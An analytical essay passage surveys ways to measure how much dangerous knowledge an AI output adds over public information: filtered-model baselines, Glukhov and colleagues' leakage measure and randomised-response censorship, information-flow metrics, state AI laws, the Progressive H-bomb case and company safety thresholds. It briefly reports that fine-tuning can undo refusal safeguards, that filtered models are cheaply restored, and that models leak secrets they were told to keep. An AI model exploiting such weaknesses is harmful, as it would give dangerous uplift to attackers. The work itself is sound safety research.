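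Training a model to refuse would take fewer resources, but it would not make the model safe in this sense. *Position* (2026), a paper on attempts to make models forget, points out that the training text can still influence a model that has stopped answering. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo such safeguards, whereas their models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps.

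They wanted filtering itself to serve as a safeguard. Researchers who study how to make models forget already compare their results with filtered models because, as *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) explains, one aim in that field is for a model to behave as if it had never been trained on the undesirable data. But nobody seems to have used a filtered model to decide which answers about dangerous subjects another model may give. Anyone who tried would face two problems.

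First, a filtered model may still contain too much information, because it can infer what the filter removed. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. If a safe model can infer a dangerous method in this way, it gives the method a high probability, and the event bound allows the company's model to do the same.

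Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured something similar in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of several sizes with and without the proteins of viruses, and tested how well each could predict the effects of mutations. Going from the smallest size to the largest improved the unfiltered models' predictions for viral proteins by 0.196 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking). The filtered models improved by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% interval 13% to 60%), although they had seen no proteins labelled as viral. At the largest size, filtering severely damaged predictions for retroviruses but did almost no damage to those for the family that includes influenza. A company that used the filtered model as its baseline would conclude that training on influenza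 proteins had barely improved these predictions, which may be correct for this one test.

Second, a filtered model may contain too little information. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents from a collection of public web pages, so their filtered models lack facts that anyone with a browser can find. If the filter had removed the leaflet, the safe model would assign the correct first digit of the lock a probability of one in ten, and output A would count as 3.32 bits of forbidden information even though anyone can get the leaflet. Filtering by subject, like a list of forbidden topics, can therefore forbid public information.

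Letting the safe model look things up might fix this. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. They note that a model with a search tool probably offers limited uplift in such cases, since a person could use the search tool directly. A filtered model with a search tool would therefore be a better baseline than a filtered model alone, though it might still read and combine in minutes material that would take a person weeks.

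The baseline would also have to include what people can do to the filtered model. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance, and that this took $47 to $79 of computing even for their largest model. If a reader can download the filtered model for free, has the protein sequences and knows how to train a model, the unfiltered model saves them less than $80 and some work.

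## Measuring the leakage of an impermissible answer

A filtered model is a rough stand-in for a reader, because it may have more or less information than the people who will see the output. Glukhov and colleagues use no comparison model and directly measure how much more strongly a reader believes a forbidden answer after using a language model. Their paper, released in 2024 and published the next year at the machine learning conference ICLR, seems to be the most direct attempt to define dangerous output by what it adds. Their measure covers everything a reader has seen instead of one output at a time, because separately permissible answers can add up to an impermissible one.

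### Belief in the right answer

The definition uses a set Q of questions that a malicious person wants to answer and, for each question q in Q, a set A_q of answers that would give that person impermissible knowledge. When q is a request for the code to the first lock, A_q contains only the correct code. When q is a request for malware, A_q contains every text that includes malware.

The baseline is p(a|q), the probability that the reader gives to answer a before using the model. Write h for the record of everything the reader and the model have exchanged, and p(a|h,q) for the reader's probability afterwards. The *impermissible information leakage* is

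> p(a|h,q) × log₂ [ p(a|h,q) / p(a|q) ]

added up over the answers in A_q.

The logarithm alone would give a score of 3.17 bits both to a reader whose belief in the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and to one whose belief rises from 0.001 to 0.009, because both have become nine times as confident. But the first reader is now nearly sure of the answer, while the second will still almost certainly get it wrong. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by the final belief, which gives 0.9 × 3.17 = 2.85 bits for the first reader and 0.009 × 3.17 = 0.03 bits for the second.

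This works well on the first lock. If a reader learns the three digits one at a time, and we score each against what the reader believed just before, the digits leak 0.03, 0.33 and 3.32 bits. Their values to the burglar with a single try are in the same proportions. But these scores add up to only 3.69 bits, while learning the whole code at once would leak 9.97. A company that reset the baseline after every output would therefore undercount the leakage, so it has to keep measuring from the reader's original belief.

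Some comparisons still look odd. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.1 scores 0.66 bits, more than the 0.54 bits for a rise from 0.5 to 0.8, although the first improves a burglar's chance of success on a single try by about 10 percentage points and the second by 30.

The measure also depends on the wording of the answer list, so answers that mean the same thing have to count as one. Suppose A_q includes both "427" and "four two seven", and a reader who already knows the code gives each wording a probability of one half. An output that prints the digits raises the probability of "427" to one and scores 1 bit, although the reader has learned nothing about the lock.

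A more serious problem is that p(a|q) describes what the reader believes, not what the reader could find out. In the experiments, the readers were small downloadable language models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, that answered from memory. If one of them picked up a textbook fact from a larger model, the fact counted as leakage. Glukhov and colleagues call the measured leakage marginal risk, but a person can also use a search engine. Letting the reader consult public sources before recording p(a|q) seems an easy fix.

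They also left out questions where the small model already gave one answer a probability above about 97%. This excludes cases where the reader has little left to learn, but also cases where the reader is confidently wrong and may have the most to learn.

### Why wrong answers do not count

Glukhov and colleagues reject mutual information, the more usual choice, because it rises as a reader grows more confident in any answer, including a harmless wrong one. They consider it "perfectly acceptable" for a reader to become certain of a permissible answer, but that would exceed a limit on mutual information if the reader had been very uncertain before.

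The table compares their measure with relative entropy, whose average is mutual information, and with the plain logarithm. The reader has the leaflet for the first lock and one afternoon for the second, and comes to assign D a probability of 90%.

| Output | Belief in the right code | Relative entropy (bits) | Log-ratio (bits) | Impermissible leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (repeats the leaflet) | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
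| B (second digit) | 0.01 → 0.1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| C (correct code) | 0.001 → 1 | 9.97 | 9.97 | 9.97 |
| D (wrong code) | 0.001 → 0.0001 | 8.50 | −3.32 | −0.0003 |

Relative entropy gives the wrong code a score close to that of the correct one. The log-ratio handles D correctly but scores B at a third of C, although a burglar with B and one try still fails nine times in ten. Impermissible leakage scores B at a thirtieth of C and D very close to zero, which seems right if the only goal is to keep the lock shut.

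### A limit on average leakage

For rules that a company must set in advance, Glukhov and colleagues take the average leakage over the outputs that the model might give. Call this average L. An *information censorship mechanism* is a procedure that may alter or withhold the model's answers and that guarantees

> L ≤ ε for every prior p in Φ and every choice of k prompts

Here ε is the limit in bits, and Φ is a list of beliefs that readers might start with. As with Pufferfish, the guarantee covers only readers whose starting beliefs are on the list.

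They describe one such mechanism, *randomised response*, which they adapted from coin-toss surveys like the one about safe codes. With probability t, the mechanism passes on the model's answer. Otherwise it returns a safe reply, such as an empty one, which must leak nothing. The probability is

> t = min( ε / L_max, 1 )

where L_max is the largest average leakage that any listed reader could get from any single prompt to the uncensored model. In words, if the worst prompt would leak twenty times the limit, the mechanism answers one time in twenty.

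Suppose a question has four possible answers, one of them right, and the reader gives each a probability of 0.25. A full answer raises the reader's probability for the right one from 0.25 to 1 and leaks log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With a limit of 0.1 bits, t is 0.1 / 2, or 5%, so the reader gets the full answer one time in twenty and nothing otherwise. The average leakage is within the limit, but most people would not expect a limit of 0.1 bits to allow full disclosure that often.

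Repeated asking makes this worse, because a reader who asks the same question in 20 separate conversations, with an independent random choice each time, gets the answer with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep the average total leakage over 20 tries at 0.1 bits, the mechanism could answer on each try only about 0.26% of the time.

A limit on each output would be much stricter. With a limit of 0.1 bits, the reader's belief could never rise from 25% to more than about 31%. But a company can't enforce such a limit just by withholding any answer that exceeds it, because a refusal can also reveal the answer. If a reader asks whether the second digit of the lock is 7, and the model says no when it isn't but refuses to answer when it is, the refusal tells the reader that the digit is 7. Randomised response avoids this because whether the model answers doesn't depend on what the answer is.

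Suppose another reader initially gives the answer a probability of one in a million. The same full answer leaks log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.9 bits, so t falls to 0.5%. The mechanism uses a single t, which must keep leakage within the limit for every reader in Φ, so the least informed reader determines its value. The reader with four options now also gets an answer only one time in 200. This seems backwards, because someone who has narrowed a dangerous question down to four options is probably closer to doing harm than someone who has no idea.

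A company could measure leakage over a smaller set of readers. *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions for Privacy Mechanisms* (2026) does this for databases by constraining entropy, so that only attackers with bounded knowledge count. The censorship mechanism would need the opposite constraint, to exclude readers who know too little to be dangerous.

L_max also covers every prompt. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if safe replies are worthless, the censored model is exactly t times as useful as the original wherever a company applies the mechanism. If the company applied it to every prompt with a t of 0.5%, someone who asked for a soup recipe would get it one time in 200. The company would want to exempt harmless prompts like this one, but then it would have to decide which prompts could leak anything, most easily with a list of topics.

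### Adding up several outputs

Checking every combination of k prompts is hopeless in practice, so Glukhov and colleagues offer a theorem that needs only the limit for one prompt:

> L for k prompts ≤ kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + D_k

D_j measures how far the jth exchange depends on the earlier ones once the right answer is fixed. These terms are zero if a single true answer determines each output. Ten outputs with a limit of 0.1 bits each would then leak at most 1 bit in total.

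The theorem fails on Carnap and Bar-Hillel's two sentences about 64 kinds of object. Together they rule out every kind except kind 1. Suppose kind 1 is the impermissible answer. Either sentence alone raises the reader's belief in it from 1/64 to 1/32 and leaks 1/32 × 1 = 0.03 bits. The truth determines both sentences, so the dependence terms are zero and the theorem limits the total leakage to 0.06 bits. But a reader who has both sentences is certain of kind 1, so the leakage is 6 bits.

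Part of the problem is that the definition and the proof use different averages. The definition averages over the outputs the model actually gives, while the proof averages over the outputs the reader would have expected beforehand. Even with the proof's average, the two outputs leak 0.016 bits each and 0.094 bits together, which is more than their sum. The remaining error is in the last step of the proof, which sums probabilities over all possible answers, although the measure counts only the impermissible ones. This step is correct for ordinary mutual information, which includes every answer. Ignoring the harmless answers gave the measure its good result on D, but it also removed the guarantee about combined outputs.

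The choice of average also changes the mechanism. Under the proof's version, a reader who starts at one in a million is almost certain that the answer will turn out to be something else, so a full answer counts as only 0.00002 bits and the mechanism could give it every time. The figures of 5% and 0.5% come from the definition as Glukhov and colleagues state it. That definition seems to be the one a company should want, since the company may know which answer is right.

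### What honest users lose

Randomised response is a blunt method, and a cleverer mechanism might do better. Glukhov and colleagues therefore also derive a bound for every possible mechanism. Suppose an honest user wants to answer a question x, and measure the mechanism's usefulness by how much information its output gives about x. Then

> I(x; output) ≤ ε + min over q and p of [ H(x | q) + I_other(q; output) ]

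The minimum runs over every malicious question q in Q and every listed reader p. H(x | q) is the uncertainty that someone who knew the answer to the malicious question would still have about the honest one. I_other is the information the output gives about the permissible answers to q.

This bound means that an honest user can learn only a little about anything the impermissible answer would settle. An owner who has forgotten the code of the first lock asks the same question as the burglar, so H(x | q) is zero, and the owner can learn at most ε plus whatever the output reveals about wrong codes. The bound doesn't restrict someone who asks about the history of locks, because they would learn almost nothing about that history from one code.

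The third lock is a more awkward case because its code is yesterday's rainfall plus 217. If Φ includes the burglar who has the note with this rule, he can also work out how much rain fell from the code. The bound then applies even to someone who only wants a weather report.

The formula gives an upper limit, and users may get less than it allows. It also counts all information as equally useful, but an owner who needs one particular code may not care how many bits the model provides about others. Glukhov and colleagues used ordinary filters in their experiments and did not measure how much a real mechanism would reduce usefulness.

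### Measuring an attacker's best guess

In computer security, the field of *quantitative information flow* studies how much a program's visible output reveals about a secret input. Many of its measures score leakage by how much better an attacker can guess the secret after seeing the output. Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, argued that entropy and mutual information do not give satisfactory security guarantees.

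Mutual information can rate a program as safer even when its output makes the secret easier to guess, as one of Smith's examples shows. Issa, Wagner and Kamath generalize the example to secrets of any length in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018). Suppose two programs handle a secret of 80 random bits. The first prints the whole secret if the last three bits are zeros, and otherwise prints only the number 1. The second always prints the first 11 bits. The first program provides 10.17 bits of mutual information and the second provides 11, so the first looks slightly safer. But an attacker who sees the first program's output can name the whole secret at least one time in eight, whereas the second program leaves 69 bits to guess.

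*Min-entropy leakage* ranks them the other way. It is

> log₂ [ chance of a correct best guess with the output / chance without it ]

where the chance with the output is an average over the possible outputs. The first program leaks about 77 bits on this measure and the second leaks 11.

The randomised-response mechanism resembles the first program because it occasionally reveals everything. With four options and t = 5%, a reader's chance of guessing correctly rises from 25% to 28.75%, and the min-entropy leakage is 0.20 bits. With a million equally likely options and t = 0.5%, the chance rises from one in a million to about one in 200, and the leakage is 12.3 bits. Measured by subtraction, however, the reader with four options gains 3.75 percentage points and the reader with a million gains only half a point. Glukhov and colleagues' measure gives 0.1 bits in both cases, so the three methods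 rank the two readers' gains differently.

Issa and colleagues prefer division to subtraction because attackers usually want things that are hard to guess, such as passwords, for which any difference looks small. For dangerous knowledge, subtraction may be closer to what a company cares about, since a reader who still fails 99.99% of the time is not much of a threat even after improving a hundredfold. (If millions of people ask, though, small differences add up.)

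*g-leakage* allows for attackers with goals other than guessing the secret in one try. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced a function g(w, x) that gives an attacker's gain from action w when the secret is x. The attacker picks the action with the highest expected gain, and leakage is the increase in that gain. The function can reward close guesses, partial guesses, or success within several tries.

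Output B raises a burglar's chance of opening the first lock from 1% to 10% with one try, and from 10% to 100% with ten tries. Its impermissible leakage is 0.33 bits in both cases, because the measure depends only on the reader's belief in the right code and not on what the reader can do with that belief.

A gain function can also weight answers by harm. Suppose opening a bank vault is worth 1 and opening a garden shed is worth 0.01, and each has a three-digit code. An output that gives the code raises the expected gain by 0.999 for the vault and by 0.00999 for the shed. Dividing the expected gain with the output by the expected gain without it would hide this difference, because the ratio is 1,000 in both cases. A company that wants to treat the vault more strictly than the shed should therefore use the difference rather than the ratio. Impermissible leakage has no such weights, so every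 answer in A_q counts the same, whether it would help someone kill thousands of people or break into a shed.

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) applies the gain function to the attacker's probability of guessing correctly. This resembles multiplying by the final belief, but it lets the designer choose the weighting.

### When nobody knows what the attacker wants

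All these measures need someone to describe the attacker. *Maximal leakage*, the measure that Issa and colleagues propose, instead takes the worst case over everything an attacker might want to guess about the secret. For a secret X and an output Y it is

> log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y|x)

One finds the highest probability that any secret gives to each possible output y, then adds up these probabilities over all outputs. A leakage of ℓ bits means the output can multiply the chance of guessing anything about X by at most 2^ℓ, so it can add at most 1 − 2^−ℓ to that chance. For 0.1 bits, this limit is about 7 percentage points.

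The formula uses only a list of possible secrets, not the reader's prior. Issa and colleagues also prove that the result stays the same if the attacker chooses a goal after seeing the output, makes several guesses, needs only an approximate answer or has any other gain function. A company therefore doesn't have to specify most of what it otherwise would. But because the measure covers every goal, it doesn't distinguish dangerous information from harmless information, and neither do Goldreich and Petrank's bits of knowledge. To use the measure here, a company has to decide what counts as the secret, which again requires it to specify the target capability.

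Leakage would also be very hard to estimate for text. Issa and colleagues prove that the number of samples required grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and a language model can write more different paragraphs than anyone could sample. They recommend designing systems so that the leakage can be calculated rather than estimated.

When outputs depend only on the secret, their combined maximal leakage is at most the sum of their individual leakages. In the example with 64 kinds, the two yes/no questions leak 1 bit each and 2 bits together. The total is only 2 bits because the measure averages over all possible pairs of replies, and the pair that singles out kind 1 is rare. Issa and colleagues say they accept such events if the probability is low enough.

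*Pointwise maximal leakage* scores each output separately. *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025) defines it as the largest factor by which that output could raise any attacker's expected gain. Each of the two revealing replies scores 1 bit, but the pair scores 6 bits because together they raise the probability of kind 1 from 1/64 to 1. The measure therefore detects the rare case, but two small scores no longer guarantee a small total. A company would have to choose between a total that is reliable only on average and a score that it must recalculate for everything the reader has seen.

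Scoring a single output by the change in an attacker's chance of guessing the secret can also be misleading. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) considers monitors that watch a program as it runs and stop it if it has leaked too much. In one of its examples, a secret has three possible values with probabilities of 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16, and the output rules out the most likely one. The attacker learns that their best guess was wrong, but their chance of guessing correctly falls from 7/8 to 1/2, so subtracting the old chance from the new one gives a negative score, as if the output had made them worse off.

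Soares and colleagues fix this by scoring both guesses against the better-informed beliefs, which they call the baseline. (Work on uplift uses that word in nearly the opposite sense.) The old guess then has no chance of being right and the new one has a chance of 1/2, so the gain is 1/2. Impermissible leakage avoids the problem differently, by tracking the reader's belief in the right answer. If the secret is one of the two unlikely values, that belief rises from 1/16 to 1/2, and the leakage is 1.5 bits.

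### Secrets that leak without appearing

Little published work seems to criticise or extend Glukhov and colleagues' definitions directly. Two projects from 2026 measure leakage by what a reader can infer, but in both, the secret comes from the model's instructions or other text it has just received, not from general knowledge.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave language models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but a guesser choosing between two candidate words picked the right one up to 79% of the time in one test, against 50% by chance. If we take 79% as the guesser's belief in the right word, the impermissible leakage is 0.52 bits. Models with 3 or 8 billion parameters leaked nothing measurable, while in two families of models the guesser's success jumped to 83–84% at 12 billion parameters or more.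 The leakage occurred in longer pieces of writing but not in short jokes. A filter that searched for the secret word would have passed every story, so this is good evidence for measuring what a reader infers.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) formalizes this kind of inference as a game. An adversary tries to work out a hidden yes/no fact about the text a model has received, using only harmless-looking outputs. The adversary may study the model in advance and knows which texts are likely, so it can compare the model's outputs when the fact is true with its outputs when the fact is false. This adversary is far better prepared than a small model answering from memory, so a leakage score obtained with a weak reader could be much too low for a determined one.

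### Multiple-choice questions about weapons

Calculating these numbers requires questions with known answers, so Glukhov and colleagues used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has one correct option, which becomes the only member of A_q. The reader's belief in that option is the probability that the small model gives to it as the next word.

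The questions are a proxy, as their name indicates. Glukhov and colleagues note that subject experts did not consider the questions and answers explicitly dangerous. They therefore kept only those that at least one of two automatic filters flagged as unsafe, which left 126 questions on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on computer security. In an earlier version, they used only one of the filters and found 35 on biology and 64 on chemistry. Adding the second filter roughly quadrupled the number of "impermissible" questions in those two subjects, so the target capability in these experiments depends heavily on how two small models classify the questions. Using filters to define the target is also odd, because the definition is supposed to improve on filters.

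Some of the questions are only loosely connected to weapons. One asks what a short computer program will print, which anyone could find out by running it. Another asks what concentration of a toxic gas is dangerous to people, which a safety officer needs to know as much as a poisoner does.

A multiple-choice question itself provides much of the information needed to answer it. Suppose a question about the second lock offers 427, 385, 702 and 210 as possible codes. A reader who had 1,000 codes to consider now has four. The question has provided log₂ 250 = 7.97 of the 9.97 bits before the model writes anything, and output C can leak only 2 more. Real attackers don't get a list of four options that includes the right one, so a multiple-choice test can understate how much an output would tell them. It can also overstate this, because a reader who learns that three options are wrong will choose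 the fourth without understanding why it is right.

A multiple-choice test also leaves out nearly everything else the reader would have to do in practice, such as thinking of the question, obtaining materials, carrying out the steps in order and noticing when something has gone wrong. Someone could answer every question about locks correctly and still be unable to open one. A text that taught the practical skill might not change any answer on the test, so its measured leakage would be zero.

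WMDP is still useful for comparing models and for checking whether developers have removed knowledge from a model. Glukhov and colleagues applied a removal method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its overall WMDP score fell from 66% to 37.5% (guessing would give 25%), and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 76%. These scores measure how well a model answers questions, so finding out how much it helps people do something requires giving them the model and watching them try.

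## Laws and company rules that subtract public information

Several American laws on AI define a disaster to which an AI model might contribute, then exclude harm that results from information people could already get elsewhere. The large AI companies have similar safety rules, which usually depend on whether a model gives people dangerous help they would otherwise lack. Legislators and companies both have to describe the baseline in ordinary words, and small differences in wording change what counts as dangerous.

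### The wording of the laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have stopped developers from releasing a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed the milder *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

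The original version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had no exclusion for public information. The amended text, in the Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's exclusion word for word. IAPP's *The new frontier* explains that the governor had made an amendment a condition of approving the act.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as first passed |
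|---|---|---|---|
| How available the information must be | "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" | "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" | No exclusion |
| Where it must be available | "from sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative" | "from a source other than a foundation model" | No exclusion |
| Help with weapons that counts | Causing or materially enabling mass casualties | "Expert-level assistance" that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Causing or materially enabling at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |
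| Position in December 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force in California since 1 January 2026; takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027 | Replaced in March 2026 |

In November, New York announced a special unit to enforce its act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a third law, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that it closely follows the other two states' definitions. Congress could still override all three laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would also displace state AI laws.

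### Whose access, which sources and what form

SB 1047's exclusion for publicly available information covered what an "ordinary person" could reasonably get. A commenter on the post *My takes on SB 1047* pointed out that a developer could therefore be liable for passing on public information that an ordinary person would not reach. A commenter on the post *Guide to SB 1047* thought the exclusion offered little protection for skilled work, since an ordinary person isn't good at writing computer viruses.

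That second objection seems to confuse information with skill, because anyone can borrow a book on programming. But the bill did not define "accessible". It could mean that an ordinary person can find a text, or that they can also understand it. If finding it is enough, a model that explains a virology paper in plain language adds nothing, even though a novice may be unable to use the paper without the explanation.

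Some critics also thought it unfair that a developer might be liable for a clear explanation of public science when a popular teacher who posted the same explanation online would not be. The usual reply was that a chatbot is more like a private tutor, and a tutor who coached someone through an attack would be in serious trouble.

SB 53 does not specify who must be able to obtain the information. A paper held by only a few university libraries is publicly accessible, even if an ordinary person could not reasonably be expected to obtain it, so SB 53 probably excludes more specialist material than SB 1047 would have.

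The two California texts also differ on whether another AI model counts as a source. SB 1047 defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, or an expensive fine-tuned version of one. Cheaper models fell outside the definition, so anything they could tell an ordinary person counted as already available, and the baseline would have risen whenever they improved. SB 53 does not count a "foundation model" as a public source, and it defines the term as a model of any size that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This excludes even a free chatbot on someone's laptop, but a narrow model, such as one that only predicts protein shapes, probably still counts as a source.

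Neither text deals with chatbot answers that people republish. If someone posts one on a website, the website is a source other than a foundation model, so on a literal reading the answer has become public information. Under SB 1047, a small model trained on a covered model's answers would probably also have counted as an independent source, because the bill used "derivative" for copies of the covered model. The first RAISE Act was stricter about such models, though not for the purpose of setting a baseline of public information. It treated a model trained to imitate a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing cost more than $5 million.

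Under SB 53, whether assembling scattered public facts counts as adding information depends on whether "information" means the assembled whole or each separate fact, and the law does not settle which. Suppose a model writes a guide from forty public papers. The guide counts as new if the information is the whole guide, because nothing public has a "substantially similar form". If the information is each separate fact, the exclusion covers the entire guide, because every part of it is already public.

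Output C, the code of the second lock, is a clearer case. The public has a rule and a serial number, but no public text states the code, so C seems to count as new under SB 53. It would also have been new under SB 1047 if a month of calculation is more than we can reasonably expect of an ordinary person. Treating C as new makes more sense than Carnap and Bar-Hillel's score of zero in a rule about what real people can do, although nobody seems to have drafted the clause with calculations in mind.

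### What the exclusions do

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act let a developer leave an excluded risk out of its assessments and reports on catastrophic risk. None of these exclusions determines which answers a model may give. The exclusion would have mattered far more in SB 1047, which prohibited releases that carried an unreasonable risk. The first RAISE Act had a similar prohibition, but New York removed it in the amendment.

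The range of covered capabilities also narrowed. SB 1047 covered a model that gave "precise instructions" for a sufficiently damaging cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so that part of the definition excludes a model that instructs a human hacker, however much information it adds.

The first RAISE Act had a causation test instead of an exclusion. Harm done by a human attacker counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor", the attacker's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls this standard narrower than California's.

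The substantial-factor test is narrower than subtraction in most cases, but it could cover a case that subtraction excuses. Lawyers use the test partly for harms with more than one sufficient cause. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire made a difference given the other, yet courts have held whoever started one of them responsible. A developer whose model gave a burglar a code that was also in a library book might be in the same position, though under SB 53 the developer could argue that the code was already public.

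### A magazine article about the hydrogen bomb

By contrast, the U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats all data about the design of nuclear weapons as "restricted data" unless the government has declassified them. The definition does not depend on who produced the data or where they came from, so people call such information "born secret". On this view, a private citizen who works out a design from library books has produced restricted data.

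The government tried to enforce this in *United States v. The Progressive* in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and said the article drew on public sources and interviews. The magazine wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy asked the magazine not to publish parts of the article, and the government went to court when the magazine refused.

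The magazine's lawyers argued that the material was already available to "any diligent seeker", a far more capable reader than SB 1047's ordinary person. They added that the article could not enable anyone to build a bomb, because that takes the resources of an industrial state. The government replied that some of the material had never been public. It also argued that it could censor facts from the public domain if someone combined them into a whole that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. The government was making the argument about compilations that Quist later rejected, and applying it to a person who had never promised to keep a secret.

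Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but found that it contained important concepts that were not public. These might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Warren therefore did compare the article with public knowledge, and his concern was how much sooner a country could build the bomb with it.

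Warren also weighed the harm of wrongly stopping the article, which would damage the freedom of the press, against the harm of wrongly allowing it, which could contribute to nuclear war and kill the people who hold that freedom. This reasoning is powerful, but it would justify suppressing almost anything that carried even a small chance of a large enough disaster. It also offers little guidance on how much an article must add before a court should step in.

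No higher court decided the question. While the appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. Under the born-secret rule, Hansen's letter should have made no difference, because publication does not declassify anything. But the government behaved as if the letter had made so much of the information available that the article no longer added enough to be worth suppressing.

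### The companies' thresholds

SB 53 gives some legal force to rules that companies write for themselves. A large developer must publish the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities potentially catastrophic, and comply with its own framework. The company may choose a different baseline for those thresholds from the one in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a violation can cost up to $1 million, although it is legally unclear what would count as one.

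The table gives the main thresholds for biological and chemical weapons from four company documents published in 2025: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February). Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic, for instance, issued a new version in February 2026 that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

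| Company | Words for added help | Assumed actor | Year fixed in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | 2021 |
| Anthropic | "significantly help" to make or obtain, and use, a weapon | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | None |
| Google DeepMind | "uplift" that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale | Actors with low to medium resources | None |
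| Meta | "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, with "significant uplift" as a lower level | Low- and moderate-skill actors for some weapons, highly skilled ones for worse | None |

The actors these rules assume are more capable than they may sound. OpenAI's "novice" and Anthropic's science graduate both know more biology than SB 1047's ordinary person, so explaining basic laboratory terms would give them less new information. Google DeepMind describes its actor by resources, and a well-funded amateur might benefit from an answer that an expert with little money does not need.

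Of the four thresholds, only OpenAI's sets a baseline year. It compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" is the most demanding. If two rival models would each enable the same attack, neither uniquely enables it, so on a literal reading neither reaches Meta's highest level.

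None of the companies attaches a number to "meaningful" or "significantly", so an outsider can't tell how large an increase in ability would lead a company to hold a model back. Companies use question sets, expert assessments and trials with human participants to test whether a model has crossed a threshold, but someone still has to decide what result would count as meaningful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, taken mostly from the practice of other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score.

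### A rule for single answers

These thresholds apply to whole models. For single answers, OpenAI has a training method called *safe-completions*. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used it for GPT-5.

OpenAI had previously trained its models to judge whether a request was malicious and then either answer fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same details about setting off a firework material from a distance, one that looks like an engineering exercise and one that sounds slightly more suspicious. The older model o3 answered the first in full and refused the second, although either answer would have given a reader the same ability.

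The new method scores the answer instead. During training, one grader gives each answer a safety score s between 0 and 1, according to how well it keeps to a written policy, and another gives it a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

> r = h × s

Suppose a complete answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.2 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. An answer that clearly breaks the policy earns no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can still earn a reward if the model explains it well and suggests a safe alternative.

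For illegal activities, the policy's central test is "meaningful facilitation", meaning that the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Graders look at things such as step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting and help with ideas. The model may broadly describe commonly known car theft methods, but it may not give directions that someone could follow.

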